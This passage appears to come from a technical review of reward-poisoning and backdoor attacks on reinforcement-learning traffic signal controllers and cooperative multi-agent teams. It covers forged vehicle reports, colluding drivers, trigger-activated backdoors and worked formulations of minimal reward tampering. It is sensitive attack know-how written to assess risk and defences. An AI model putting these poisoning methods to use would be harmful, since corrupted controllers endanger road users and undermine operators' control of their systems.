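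The effect of false reports also depends on the form of the reward. In the example, the reward measures the change in the queue, so 24 phantom vehicles subtract 0.6 when they appear and add 0.6 when they disappear. While their number stays constant, they have no direct effect on the reward. The two errors cancel in the undiscounted total, but they fall on different decisions, so the agent misjudges both. If the reward were minus the queue length, the phantom vehicles would lower it at every decision. This would do less harm if it affected all phases equally, because their ranking would stay the same, so false reports distort learning most when they vary with the agent's choices.

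A roadside attacker can't alter a policy that was trained entirely in a simulator and is now frozen. Tampering with it would require access to the developer's simulator, code or files. If the operator periodically retrains on logged field data, a false report can't change the policy until the next retraining. With online learning, it can do so at the next update.

Freezing the policy does not fully protect a system if another part keeps learning. For example, Zou and colleagues' controller in China relies on a forecasting model that keeps learning, so a month of false counts could distort the forecasts, and therefore the signal plans, without changing the policy.

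### What the attacker wants, knows and can afford

Any lasting loss of performance is enough for an attacker who wants general congestion. Other attackers want a target policy, such as one that starves a particular side street of green time. A selfish attacker wants green lights for certain vehicles, whatever the effect on other traffic. A backdoor can achieve this without being noticed. In *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023), a special driving behaviour triggers the backdoor, and the signal then responds only to the waiting time of the attacker's vehicle. This backdoor has a negligible effect on normal operation. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of data both in training and after deployment.

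These aims require different amounts of access. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that general degradation typically requires access to more of the training data than a targeted attack, which can succeed with a few well-chosen samples. That work covers cameras and other vehicle sensors, but the reasoning probably applies to signals too. Degrading a controller everywhere means corrupting its values in many states, while blocking one approach may require corrupting them in only a few.

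An attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the learning algorithm and its data (white-box) to almost none (black-box). In the sign-flip example, an attacker could predict the reversal only if they knew the learning rate (0.1) and the values of the two phases (1 and 1.00). An attacker without this information could still flip rewards, but many of the flips would not affect a decision. Slooff and colleagues' attacker is between these extremes, since it knows the program but not the program's learned values. White-box access is a strong assumption, but the main reason to study it, given by NIST, is that it tests a system against the worst case.

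An attack budget can limit the false rewards or the means of producing them, such as forged vehicles, stolen credentials or compromised junctions. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) assigns a separate budget to each attacker and a separate cost to each attacker-victim pair. This suits a road network, where some roadside cabinets may be much easier to reach than others.

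### How plausible is each kind of access?

False vehicle reports are the best-supported route for tampering in the traffic literature. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many vehicles. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq, 2020) assumes that the attacker has compromised a vehicle's on-board radio unit, knows the layout of the junctions and has watched their traffic for a long time. To avoid detection, the attacker keeps the number of forged vehicles within each lane's capacity.

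On a simulated grid, the mean waiting time around three junctions was 154 seconds under actuated control. Learned control cut this by about 52 seconds, but the attack then added about 98, so drivers waited about 45 seconds longer than under actuated control. A defence that gave reports the least weight on roads with the most spare capacity reduced the lost time by about 49%, but it made control about 25% worse when there was no attack.

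Forged vehicles can also disrupt controllers that do not learn. When Al Mallah and colleagues simulated actuated signals in downtown Montréal, forged vehicles added about 23 seconds of delay at one junction and 34 seconds across three. Only signals that ignore live traffic are immune. *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, from the U.S. university consortium CCAT, describes a simulation of four Minnesota intersections in which false counts quickly degraded a reinforcement learning controller but did not affect a fixed-time controller.

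Drivers may also have a motive to lie. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulated 493 vehicles in Monaco, 30 of which could each claim to be up to ten vehicles. The colluders could not see the signals' policy and learned by trial and error when to exaggerate. Their average waiting time fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while that of other drivers rose from 25.3 to 40.9. But colluders who always claimed to be ten vehicles waited only 2.0 seconds, so they gained almost all of the benefit without learning or coordination.

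A vehicle would need several valid certificates to make such claims, so strict certification would be an obstacle. Saleh and colleagues assume either several forged identities or a compromised device that reports the total for a whole approach, and do not claim that one authenticated vehicle can appear as many. Cooperative perception, a newer technology, may make attacks easier because connected vehicles also report the other vehicles they detect, so one forged vehicle can report an entire queue. Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, raised average delay by 62.5% this way, also without access to the controller's policy.

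These experiments show that a plausible attacker could falsify the reports from which an online learner might calculate its rewards, but they are not yet evidence of poisoning. Al Mallah and colleagues warn that forged vehicles can distort the agents' rewards and produce poor policies, though they trained their agents in normal traffic and attacked them afterwards. Qu and colleagues likewise attacked signals that had finished training, and Saleh and colleagues froze the policy and computed rewards from the true traffic.

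This casts doubt on Qu and colleagues' recommendation to update the signals' policy frequently. They reason that colluders might need a year or more of real traffic to learn how to exploit a policy. But frequent updates would do little against vehicles that always claim the maximum, and if the policy were retrained on the vehicles' reports, the colluders could influence the policy itself.

Research on poisoning other transport systems does deal with training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, argue that crowdsourced travel data is easy to poison, because any malicious or hacked user can contribute to it. Their attacker chooses the poisoned data x to solve this problem:

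minimise |S(x) − y\*|, subject to ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ

Here x̄ is the clean data, S(x) is the model that results from training on x, y\* is the model the attacker wants, and δ is the budget. The case that an attacker could access the data is convincing. The assumption that the attacker fully knows the model and all its training data is harder to accept, because an ordinary contributor would not. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a program that detects lane changes, so their results are only indirect evidence about signals.

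Many studies of reward poisoning do not explain how the attacker gains access to the reward. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a wireless-network study, assumes an attacker who can alter rewards and knows the environment and the Q-learning algorithm. This attacker flips or shrinks the reward whenever the agent is doing well. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites multi-agent studies by Liu and Lai and by Wu and colleagues in which the attacker can corrupt rewards, actions or both. Rathbun and colleagues report that the earlier backdoor attacks TrojDRL and SleeperNets also depend on changing rewards.

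Ren and colleagues published a reward attack on traffic signal control in 2024. Saleh and colleagues class it as unrealistic because it changes an internal quantity, not a message that someone could physically inject. Their assessment is fair for a roadside attacker, but an insider or a software supplier could change the reward directly, and false reports could change it indirectly wherever a controller learns online.

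The route also determines how much effort a change takes. In the running example, each phantom vehicle shifts one reward by 0.025, so flipping a reward from 0.3 to −0.3 takes 24 phantom vehicles, although nine would be enough to reverse the agent's preference. Someone who can edit the reward code can make a large change as easily as a small one, and is limited mainly by the risk of detection.

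## How much must rewards change before agents learn an attacker's policy?

An attacker who wants agents to learn a target policy must make that policy look better to them than every alternative. The required change is easiest to calculate for a single learner that receives r + δ instead of the true reward r, where δ is the attacker's change.

### One learner

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, considered a learner that trains on logged data. The attacker may edit any reward in the log but wants to change as little as possible in total:

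minimise Σ|δ|, subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

The constraint applies to every state s and every action a other than the target action π†(s). Q is the return the learner calculates from the poisoned log, and ε is a positive margin. Without the margin, the target action could tie with another action, and the learner might choose either.

One of their test problems resembles a two-phase signal. In either phase, the agent can hold for a reward of 1 or switch for a reward of 0. The log has one record of each choice in each phase, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Always holding is worth 10, while switching once and then holding is worth 9. The attacker wants the agent to switch at every decision, with switching worth at least 1 more than holding. Let x be the false reward for holding and y the false reward for switching. Always switching is then worth 10y, and holding once before always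 switching is worth x + 9y, so the attacker needs y ≥ x + 1. Reporting 0 for holding and 1 for switching meets this condition. It changes each of the four rewards by 1, for a total of 4, and no smaller total change would work.

Ma and colleagues proved that the attacker's problem always has a solution if rewards can take any value. They also bounded its cost:

½(1 − γ) × D × (fewest records of any action in any state) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) × D × (all records)

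D is the target's largest shortfall from the best alternative in any state, plus the margin. In the example, D is 2, so the required reward change is between 0.1 and 7.6. These bounds are loose, but an attacker can calculate them from the clean log before designing the attack.

Some attackers face a limit on each change instead of on the total. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a Q-learning agent that learns online while an attacker shifts each reward by at most Δ. A constant shift of Δ adds up to Δ ÷ (1 − γ) over all future decisions, so the agent's estimates eventually stay within that distance of the true values. The attacker can't reverse the order of two actions whose true values differ by more than twice that distance. The agent therefore ends up with the correct policy if

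Δ < ½(1 − γ) × (smallest lead of the best action in any state)

If the target's largest shortfall replaces the smallest lead in this formula, the result is a limit below which the agent may learn something wrong but never the complete target policy. The attacker is certain to succeed eventually if

Δ > ½(1 + γ) × (largest shortfall of the target in any state)

In the two-phase example, the lead and the shortfall are both 1, so attacks fail if they change rewards by less than 0.05 and succeed above 0.95. The theorems don't cover the range between, but a direct calculation shows that any fixed change above 0.5 makes an attack succeed, because it raises the reward for switching above the reward for holding. With γ at 0.99, as in several traffic studies, the guaranteed-safe limit drops to 0.005, although a fixed change must still exceed 0.5. One phantom vehicle in the earlier example changes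 a reward by 0.025, five times that limit. The guarantee is therefore too cautious to certify most signal controllers, and exceeding the limit is poor evidence that an attack would work.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action earns much more reward than the alternatives. To protect against false vehicle counts, the designer would have to widen this gap relative to the change in reward an attacker can forge. Multiplying every reward by ten would not help, since each phantom vehicle would then count for ten times as much.

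They also found that an attacker who applies the same change whenever a given state and action occur may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states, because the agent takes that long to visit them all. An attacker who watches the agent's current Q values can steer it to the relevant states, so the number of steps grows only polynomially. This faster attack needs larger changes and a target policy that covers only a few states.

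### When a cheap attack must fail

When a learner trains online, the attacker can keep the total change to rewards small by leaving the rewards for target actions alone and lowering the others. As the learner comes to prefer the target actions, the attacker has fewer rewards to change. Most of the theory assumes a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. Against such a learner, the total change can grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times more training requires only about ten times as much change. An attacker that altered the rewards for target actions would have to change rewards in nearly every episode.

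The approach that requires little tampering fails if the attacker can't make the alternatives look bad enough. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some environments and target policies, no attack of this kind works when false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, like the true ones. Without that restriction, changing rewards alone is enough to impose any target policy.

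Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, found an exact test for one class of problems, linear Markov decision processes. In these, a list of d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each state and action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a) · θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them. The attacker looks for false weights θ† that give the target the largest possible lead:

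maximise ε, subject to

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε
- φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ
- ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d

The constraints apply at each step of an episode, in the states that the target policy visits. The equality leaves the target's own rewards unchanged, and the last line keeps the false weights within the normal range. If the largest lead, ε\*, is positive, an attacker can impose the target on any no-regret learner with a total change to rewards that becomes negligible relative to the length of training. If ε\* is zero or negative, no attack with so small a total change works on every no-regret learner. In that case, to succeed against LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special defences, the attacker's total change must grow in proportion to the length of training. Rangi and colleagues' example of a failed reward attack has an ε\* of −0.1.

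A learner can resist an attack because it can't rate actions separately, as a one-step traffic example shows. Suppose a learner assumes that a phase's reward is proportional to the number of cars it releases. Serving north–south releases 10 cars and earns 0.3, and serving east–west releases 20 and earns 0.6. If an attacker who wants north–south leaves its reward at 0.3, the learner still estimates 0.03 per car and predicts 0.6 for east–west, so ε\* is −0.3. If the learner had a separate weight for each phase, the attacker could report 0 for east–west, and ε\* would be at least 0.3. However, the simpler learner also couldn't learn a genuine difference in reward per car between the phases.

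Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run. They first trained a program to find a linear description of each task. The attack made the learner adopt the target behaviour in 97–100% of cases where ε\* was positive, and failed in 88–93% of cases where it was not. The test predicts well, but it applies to the learned description, not the task itself. Different training runs on the same task produced descriptions that led to different predictions, so an operator could not declare a junction safe from one favourable result.

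### Several agents and one log

With several agents, the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that train on a shared log of states, joint actions and rewards. The attacker edits the rewards before the agents see the log, and does not know which algorithm they use.

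To cope with this, the attacker makes the target a dominant-strategy equilibrium, so each agent earns more from its target action than from any alternative, whatever the others do. This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own action, and a game can have several Nash equilibria. The attacker only has to assume that agents avoid actions that are always worse. Each agent can also identify its target action from its own rewards alone.

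For a single decision, the attacker's problem is:

minimise the sum of all changes to the rewards, subject to Rᵢ(target action, others' actions) ≥ Rᵢ(other action, others' actions) + ι

Rᵢ is agent i's average reward in the poisoned log, and ι is the margin. The constraint applies to every agent, every alternative action and every combination of the others' actions. The problem is a linear program, because the averages are linear in the rewards and a standard substitution removes the absolute values from the sum, so ordinary software can find the attack that changes the rewards least. For a sequence of decisions, the attacker works backwards from the last decision, replacing immediate rewards with Q values.

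Wu and colleagues give a game with two agents and two actions, in which the payoffs are (3, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 0). Action 1 is dominant for both agents, since it always earns 1 more than action 2. Suppose the log has one record of each joint action, and the attacker wants action 2 to be dominant by a margin of 0.1. Each agent must prefer action 2 in two situations, once for each choice by the other agent. In each of these four comparisons, a deficit of 1 has to become a lead of 0.1, which takes a change of 1.1. No reward appears in more than one comparison, so the minimum is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. One solution is:

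| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes action 1** | (3, 3) | (1, 2 → 3.1) |
| **Agent 1 takes action 2** | (2 → 3.1, 1) | (0 → 1.1, 0 → 1.1) |

The attacker has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Under the false payoffs, each agent does better with action 2 whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both took action 1 than if they both took action 2. Once deployed, agents that learned from this log would each receive a true reward of 0 instead of 3.

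The attacker might instead poison each agent as if it were learning alone. Wu and colleagues use the same game to show that this can lead to unnecessary changes. If the target is action 1, which is already dominant, an attacker who considers the joint actions does not need to change any rewards. But suppose the log has nine records of each joint action in which the agents choose different actions and one of each in which they choose the same action. An agent's average reward is then (1 × 3 + 9 × 1) ÷ 10 = 1.2 for action 1 and (9 × 2 + 1 × 0) ÷ 10 = 1.8 for action 2. An attacker who looks only at each agent's own actions would raise the average for action 1 by 0.7, so that it exceeds the average for action 2 by 0.1. Over ten records for each of two agents, the changes total 14.

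Wu and colleagues conclude that separate attacks "must be suboptimal", but the example shows only that they can be. With one record of each joint action, separate attacks that promote action 2 also change rewards by 4.4. The comparison also assumes that agents can see each other's actions in the log. Independent learners, which are common in traffic control, may see only their own. On the uneven log, they would choose action 2 without any tampering, so an attacker who wanted action 2 would not need the 4.4 change that the joint method would make.

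An unusual reward could reveal the attack, so *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restricts false rewards to a fixed set of values. If each agent has its own reward, two permitted values are enough to make any target dominant. The attacker assigns the higher value to the target action and the lower value to everything else. The restriction increases the total change required. If the game above allows only rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a deficit of 1 must become a lead of at least 1, and the total rises from 4.4 to 8. An attacker who forges vehicles faces a similar restriction because queue counts are whole numbers.

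### How the cost grows with the data

The agents learn from average rewards, so the total change an attacker must make grows with the number of records. With 100 records of each joint action, moving one average by 1.1 takes changes that add up to 110, and the whole attack takes 440. The average change per record stays the same. A larger log therefore protects better against an attacker who can alter a fixed number of records than against one who can run a script over the whole file.

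An attacker can poison an uneven log with less total change to the rewards. Suppose both agents usually take action 1, so the log has 100 records of that joint action and five of each other one. The attacker can make all four changes in cells with five records each, for a total change of 4 × 5 × 1.1 = 22. A log of about the same size with 29 records in every cell would require a total change of 127.6. This matters for traffic because a competent controller rarely makes bad decisions, so its log contains few true records of how badly they turn out.

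A cautious learner trusts small samples less, so it calculates a range of plausible values around each average and may consider any value within it. To be sure of success, the attacker must push the bottom of the target's range above the top of every alternative's range. If each range extends a distance ρ either side of the average, each change in the game rises from 1.1 to 1.1 + 2ρ. Caution adds little protection when the log is large, because the ranges narrow as records accumulate. If ρ is 2 ÷ √N, where N is the number of records per joint action, then with 100 records ρ is 0.2 and the total change in rewards rises from 440 to 600, or by 36%. With 10,000 records ρ is 0.02 and the total rises from 44,000 to 45,600, or by less than 4%.

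When the log is small, learners that allow for uncertainty in their reward estimates can defeat the attack. If rewards must stay between −b and b, Wu and colleagues guarantee that the single-decision attack problem has a solution when ι ≤ 2b − 2ρ. For the two-agent game with b = 4, a margin of ι = 0.1 and their standard 95% ranges, this guarantee requires at least 18 records of every joint action. The 4.4 attack on four records is therefore guaranteed only against learners that treat average rewards as exact.

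If a joint action never appears in the log, the attacker has no reward to edit, and some cautious learners will consider that action possibly better than the target. Wu and colleagues therefore require full coverage, meaning at least one record of every joint action in every state at every step. The requirement depends on the target. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) covers two agents with directly opposed interests and targets a Nash equilibrium. Its attack needs records of only the joint actions in which at least one agent takes its target action. Two agents with eight actions each would need 15 joint actions covered instead of 64. Cooperating signals have common interests, so the weaker requirement does not automatically apply to them.

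The number of agents has the largest effect. To make the target policy dominant, the attacker must consider every combination of the other agents' actions. The five junctions that Huang and colleagues controlled, with nine possible adjustments each, would need 5 × 9⁴ = 32,805 checks in every state, and sixteen junctions would need about 3.3 quadrillion. Wu and colleagues proved that the required reward change also grows exponentially with the number of agents in the worst case, which they attribute to assuming so little about the learners. Making the target only a Nash equilibrium would take 40 comparisons per state for five junctions, but the agents might then settle on a different equilibrium.

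### Agents that learn online

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker positioned between the agents and the environment. The attacker sees every state, action and reward, and can replace actions before they reach the environment or rewards before they reach the agents. Liu and Lai measure the size of an attack as the number of replaced actions plus the total change in rewards. They call an attack efficient and successful if both this total and the number of decisions that differ from the attacker's target policy become negligible relative to the length of training.

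Replacing actions alone does not always work. In one of Liu and Lai's examples, two agents each earn 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if they act differently and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect. Replacing actions can only produce rewards already in the game, and none is below 0.1, so the attacker can't make any alternative look worse than defecting. It can only make defecting look better, by sometimes replacing it with an action that earns more, and it has to keep doing this throughout training.

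An attacker who changes only rewards is also limited if the rewards must stay between 0 and 1. In Liu and Lai's example, two agents make two decisions, and the attacker again wants both to always defect. Defecting together at the first decision earns 0.2 and leads to a bad state with probability 0.9 and a good state otherwise. Any other choice reverses these odds. At the second decision, defecting together earns 0.1 in the bad state and 0.9 in the good one. Always defecting is therefore worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38 in total. If one agent departs from this policy at the first decision, the expected reward from the second is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so departing is still better even if the attacker reports a reward of 0 for it. To make departing worse, the attacker would have to report less than −0.44, which is out of range, or raise the rewards for defecting together in nearly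 every episode.

A congested road network could have the same structure. A signal phase that sends cars into a full road can earn a small reward now but cause a large loss later, and a bounded false reward for one decision may not outweigh that loss. Both agents receive the same true reward in these examples, so the limits also apply to cooperative teams.

The mixed attack combines the two powers. If an agent chooses its target action, the attacker does nothing. If it chooses anything else, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent's choice then no longer affects what happens next, only whether it is paid, so the target is always better. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment or of the learning algorithm, but the target must earn a positive true reward in every state. The number of departures from the target is at most:

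number of agents × regret bound ÷ smallest target reward

The total change to rewards is at most twice that. Suppose two agents each make a million decisions, with a regret bound of 1,000 and a smallest target reward of 0.1. They would depart from the attacker's policy at most 20,000 times in two million decisions, or 1% of the time.

Liu and Lai simulated all three attacks on the two-decision game. When the target policy was to always defect, the total tampering levelled off under the mixed attack but kept growing in proportion to the length of training under the other two. When the target policy was to defect only in the good state, all three attacks worked. The choice of target policy can therefore matter as much as what the attacker is able to change.

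An attacker who knows what outcome to promote but not which policy achieves it can first experiment for some episodes. Liu and Lai proved that, against one learning algorithm, the total amount of tampering then grows with the two-thirds power of the number of episodes. This is faster than the square-root growth typical of the mixed attack, but the average amount of tampering per episode still falls as training gets longer.

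### Do these results apply to traffic signals?

Most of the proofs assume a finite list of states that the learner treats separately. Even one junction has far too many states for that, so signal controllers use neural networks. A false reward in one state then changes estimates in others, and there is no comparable guaranteed limit on regret. Liu and Lai acknowledge the same gap in their earlier paper on replaced actions, *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They are confident that the idea would extend beyond small tables of states, but they prove results only for those and for a restricted class of targets. Experiments are needed to test whether the theory holds for neural-network learners.

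Full coverage is even less realistic. For Huang and colleagues' five junctions, a log would need to include all 59,049 joint actions in every state. The requirement is higher still for cautious learners. For two junctions with eight phases each, 1,000 possible states and an hour of decisions ten seconds apart, Wu and colleagues' sufficient condition is met only with about 2.6 million records of every joint action, in every state, at every step. No city has such a log. The attack is therefore not guaranteed to succeed, but it still could, because the proof shows only that some learners would escape it, and a neural network may fill in the missing cases from the poisoned ones.

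Liu and Lai's sufficient condition for the success of attacks that change only rewards is similarly strict. Over the same 360 decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1, all true rewards must lie within about 0.003 of each other. Traffic rewards vary far more than that, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that such attacks would work on traffic controllers, although they may.

The assumption about the attacker's knowledge is more plausible for logged data than for live training, because someone who can edit the log can also use it to estimate the averages and transitions that the linear program needs. For online training, most of the reward-only attacks require a model of the traffic. The mixed attack does not, but it requires control of the signals. On a real street, an attacker who controlled the signals could impose the target policy directly, and would gain from poisoning only because the behaviour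 would continue after the access ended. The mixed attack best fits a malicious simulator developer, who can change both the rewards and the signals from the start.

The theorems also assume that agents see the full state and reliably learn to avoid worse actions. Real signal controllers see only part of the network, and training may stop early, which can help the attacker. In the earlier sign-flip example, a single false reward reversed the agent's preference because the two phases had almost equal values. The theorems describe how much an attacker must change rewards to guarantee a lasting result. An attacker who wants only some extra congestion may need to change them much less.

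### One shared reward

Wu and colleagues' attacker edits each agent's reward separately. With a team reward, as in QMIX, one false number reaches every agent.

Suppose the team reward in the two-agent game is the average of the two payoffs. It is 3 if both agents take action 1, 1.5 if they differ and 0 if both take action 2. If each agent had its own copy of this reward, making action 2 dominant by 0.1 would take four changes of 1.6, for a total of 6.4. With a single shared reward, the attacker can lower the 3 to 1.4 and raise the 0 to 1.6. The rewards are then 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 when zero, one and two agents take action 2, so each agent gains 0.1 by switching to action 2, whatever the other does. These two changes total 3.2, half as much, because each one affects both agents.

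But a shared reward also creates a credit assignment problem for the attacker, who can no longer reward one agent and penalise another for the same joint action. To make the target dominant, the team reward must rise each time one more agent adopts it. With n agents it must rise n times, so two permitted values are no longer enough, and the margin can't exceed the range of rewards divided by n. For sixteen signals with rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible margin is 0.0625, compared with 1 if the rewards were separate.

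If one program chooses all the actions together, the attacker only has to make the target joint action earn the highest team reward, and doesn't need dominance. In the example, raising the 0 to 3.1 is enough, which changes the reward for a single joint action. Independent agents might not respond to this change. If both currently take action 1, they earn 3, and either would drop to 1.5 by switching alone.

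The mixed attack also needs adjusting. If the attacker reports a team reward of 0 whenever any agent departs from the target, then when two agents depart, neither gains by switching to it alone. The attacker can fix this by making the reward proportional to the share of agents that comply, so each agent always gains by switching to the target. With sixteen signals, one agent's choice then changes the reward by only a sixteenth of its full value, and the guaranteed limit on departures from the target is sixteen times higher.

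## How do poisoned rewards spread through a cooperating team?

A false reward at one junction can change how other signals behave, even if the attacker has no access to them. How the effect spreads depends on what the agents share during training, which may be a reward, a critic, a team value, a neural network or averaged updates. Agents that share none of these still adapt to each other's behaviour, so the effect can spread between them too. Most experiments on this use computer games and simulated robots or cars, so they are indirect evidence about traffic signals.

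### From one false reward to the whole team

Poisoned rewards spread most directly through a team reward. If an attacker flips it from 0.3 to −0.3, every agent treats the false value as a result of its own last action.

A centralised critic can spread the error to decisions whose own rewards were true. Suppose the critic values the current and next states at 1 each, and γ is 0.9. With the true reward of 0.3, the advantage is 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = 0.2, so training makes the agents' actions more likely. With the false reward of −0.3, the advantage is −0.4, so training makes them less likely. The critic also trains on the false rewards. If they lower its value for the next state from 1 to 0.5, another decision that leads to that state and truly earns 0.3 has an advantage of 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.25, so training discourages a good decision even though the attacker never changed its reward.

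In QMIX, the mixing network determines how much each agent's values change. If the team value is correct for the true reward, the flipped reward creates an error of −0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the value of each agent's chosen action changes by about 0.1 × −0.6 × w, where w is how strongly that agent's value affects the team value. The action's value falls by 0.054 for an agent with a w of 0.9 and by 0.006 for an agent with a w of 0.1. QMIX does not allow a negative w, so a single false reward can't raise the value of one agent's action while lowering another's.

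Shared parameters can spread an error or correct it. If one of sixteen junctions reports a reward of −0.3 for a decision that earns 0.3 everywhere else, the average in the training data is still about 0.26, and the shared network learns roughly the right value. But if a certain kind of jam occurs only at the compromised junction during training, the network has only false records of it to learn from. Every other junction uses the same network, so it will act on the error the first time such a jam occurs there.

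False rewards given to one agent can affect the others even when each agent learns independently. In the earlier platoon example, A no longer earned reward by releasing cars towards B once B began to favour its side street. If B learns to do this from false rewards, A learns to hold its cars back. This is the right response to B's new behaviour, so someone inspecting A's records would find nothing wrong.

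### Reward attacks on single deep learners

The first reward-poisoning experiments on neural networks used single agents. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked learners without knowing the learners' algorithm or how the environment worked. By changing the rewards in a small fraction of training steps, they made DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) agents learn poor policies in simulated control tasks.

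That attack only made the agents worse. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went further and made a single agent learn a policy of the attacker's choice. The false reward is:

true reward − Δ × d(a, π†(s))

Here d is the distance between the agent's action and the target action. With discrete actions, d is 0 if the two match and 1 otherwise. With continuous actions, such as steering, d is the distance as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so the penalty shrinks as the agent's action gets closer to the target action. The attacker needs the target policy and the agent's current state and action, but no model of the environment.

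The total change to the rewards is at most the number of steps, times Δ, times the average distance from the target. One of the agents Xu and Singh attacked was a DQN variant that trained for 240,000 steps on the MountainCar task, with Δ set to 3. If such an agent departed from the target in 10% of its steps, the changes would total 72,000. A simpler attack that also adds 3 whenever the agent takes the target action would change every reward, for a total of 720,000.

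Xu and Singh compared the two attacks under the same limit on total change, repeating each experiment ten times. The simpler attack reached the limit early, and the true rewards that followed contradicted the false ones. The targeted attack brought the agent closer to the target policy. Its effect also continued after it reached the limit, because by then the agent rarely tried other actions and so rarely received true rewards for them. The same method worked on TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, as it trained a simulated robot to run. When Δ was very small, however, the agent sometimes behaved almost as if there had been no attack.

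In *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2025) also proved how efficient the attack must be against any learner that takes nearly optimal actions for most of its training. The assumption of nearly optimal actions is reasonable for one agent in a fixed environment, but less secure for a team member, whose best action can change whenever its teammates learn.

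An attacker with more access can also choose when to poison rewards. In *When Critics Disagree*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) attacked a single SAC agent that was learning to set a radio transmitter's power and the angles of a reflecting surface to maximise the data rate. SAC trains two critics and relies on the lower of their two estimates. The attacker reads both estimates and, when the gap between them is larger than in 75% of the last 200 steps, subtracts a fixed amount from the reward with probability p. With p at 0.5, this changes roughly one reward in eight.

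The attack did more harm than one that changed every second reward, and more than one that struck when the agent was exploring. It did this while changing fewer rewards, which suggests that timing matters. But Tashman and Cherkaoui did not include an attack that changed one reward in eight at random, so they can't separate the effect of their timing from that of irregular changes. They also call the measured result the average rate in some places and the average reward in others. If it includes the false rewards, part of the drop is the amount the attacker subtracted.

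### Changing the team's reward

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) poisoned the team reward in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit in a battle. The attacker could change only this reward and knew nothing about the learning algorithm. In each training episode, the attacker flipped the sign of the highest 10% of rewards, and all the agents learned from the altered rewards.

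QMIX and MAPPO teams won 97–100% of their battles without the attack. When attacked, they won none of the 32 test games played for each combination of algorithm and team size (five or eleven), and destroyed at most 0.16 enemy units per game on average. The highest rewards come from damaging the enemy, so the attack penalised the actions that win battles. In traffic, the same attack would penalise the decisions that clear the longest queues.

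Guo and colleagues explain the result by saying the agents learned to flee. The casualty figures support this in only one of the four tests, where a QMIX team lost about two of its eleven units. In the others, the teams lost 3.7 of 5, 4.4 of 5 and all 11. A safer conclusion is that the agents stopped fighting effectively.

In these tests, Guo and colleagues also compared the two ways of training centrally, MAPPO and QMIX. When they falsified the observations of trained five-unit teams without changing the rewards, MAPPO still won 66% of games and QMIX only 9%. They suspect that MAPPO's critic or QMIX's mixing network accounts for the difference. MAPPO's advantage disappeared when they poisoned the rewards. They did not test independent learners, so the experiment doesn't show whether central training makes poisoning worse. They also did not flip the same number of rewards at random as a control.

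### Manipulating one agent

A weaker attacker may reach only one member of the team. *One4All* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that this can be enough to harm the whole team. According to *Locality-Based Action-Poisoning Attack against the Continuous Control of an Autonomous Driving Model* (2024), *One4All* presents two attacks, both on agents with discrete actions. In one, the attacker falsifies a single agent's observations without knowing its policy. In the other, the attacker has full knowledge and changes one agent's rewards and actions to implant a behaviour that a trigger activates. Both attacks reduced the team's overall performance.

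Only the triggered attack involves false rewards, so *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) classes *One4All* as a training-time attack on observations. Because the attacks happen during training, the teammates learn alongside an agent that behaves strangely, as A did with B in the platoon example. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later developed the idea of attacking a team through a single member, again with behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

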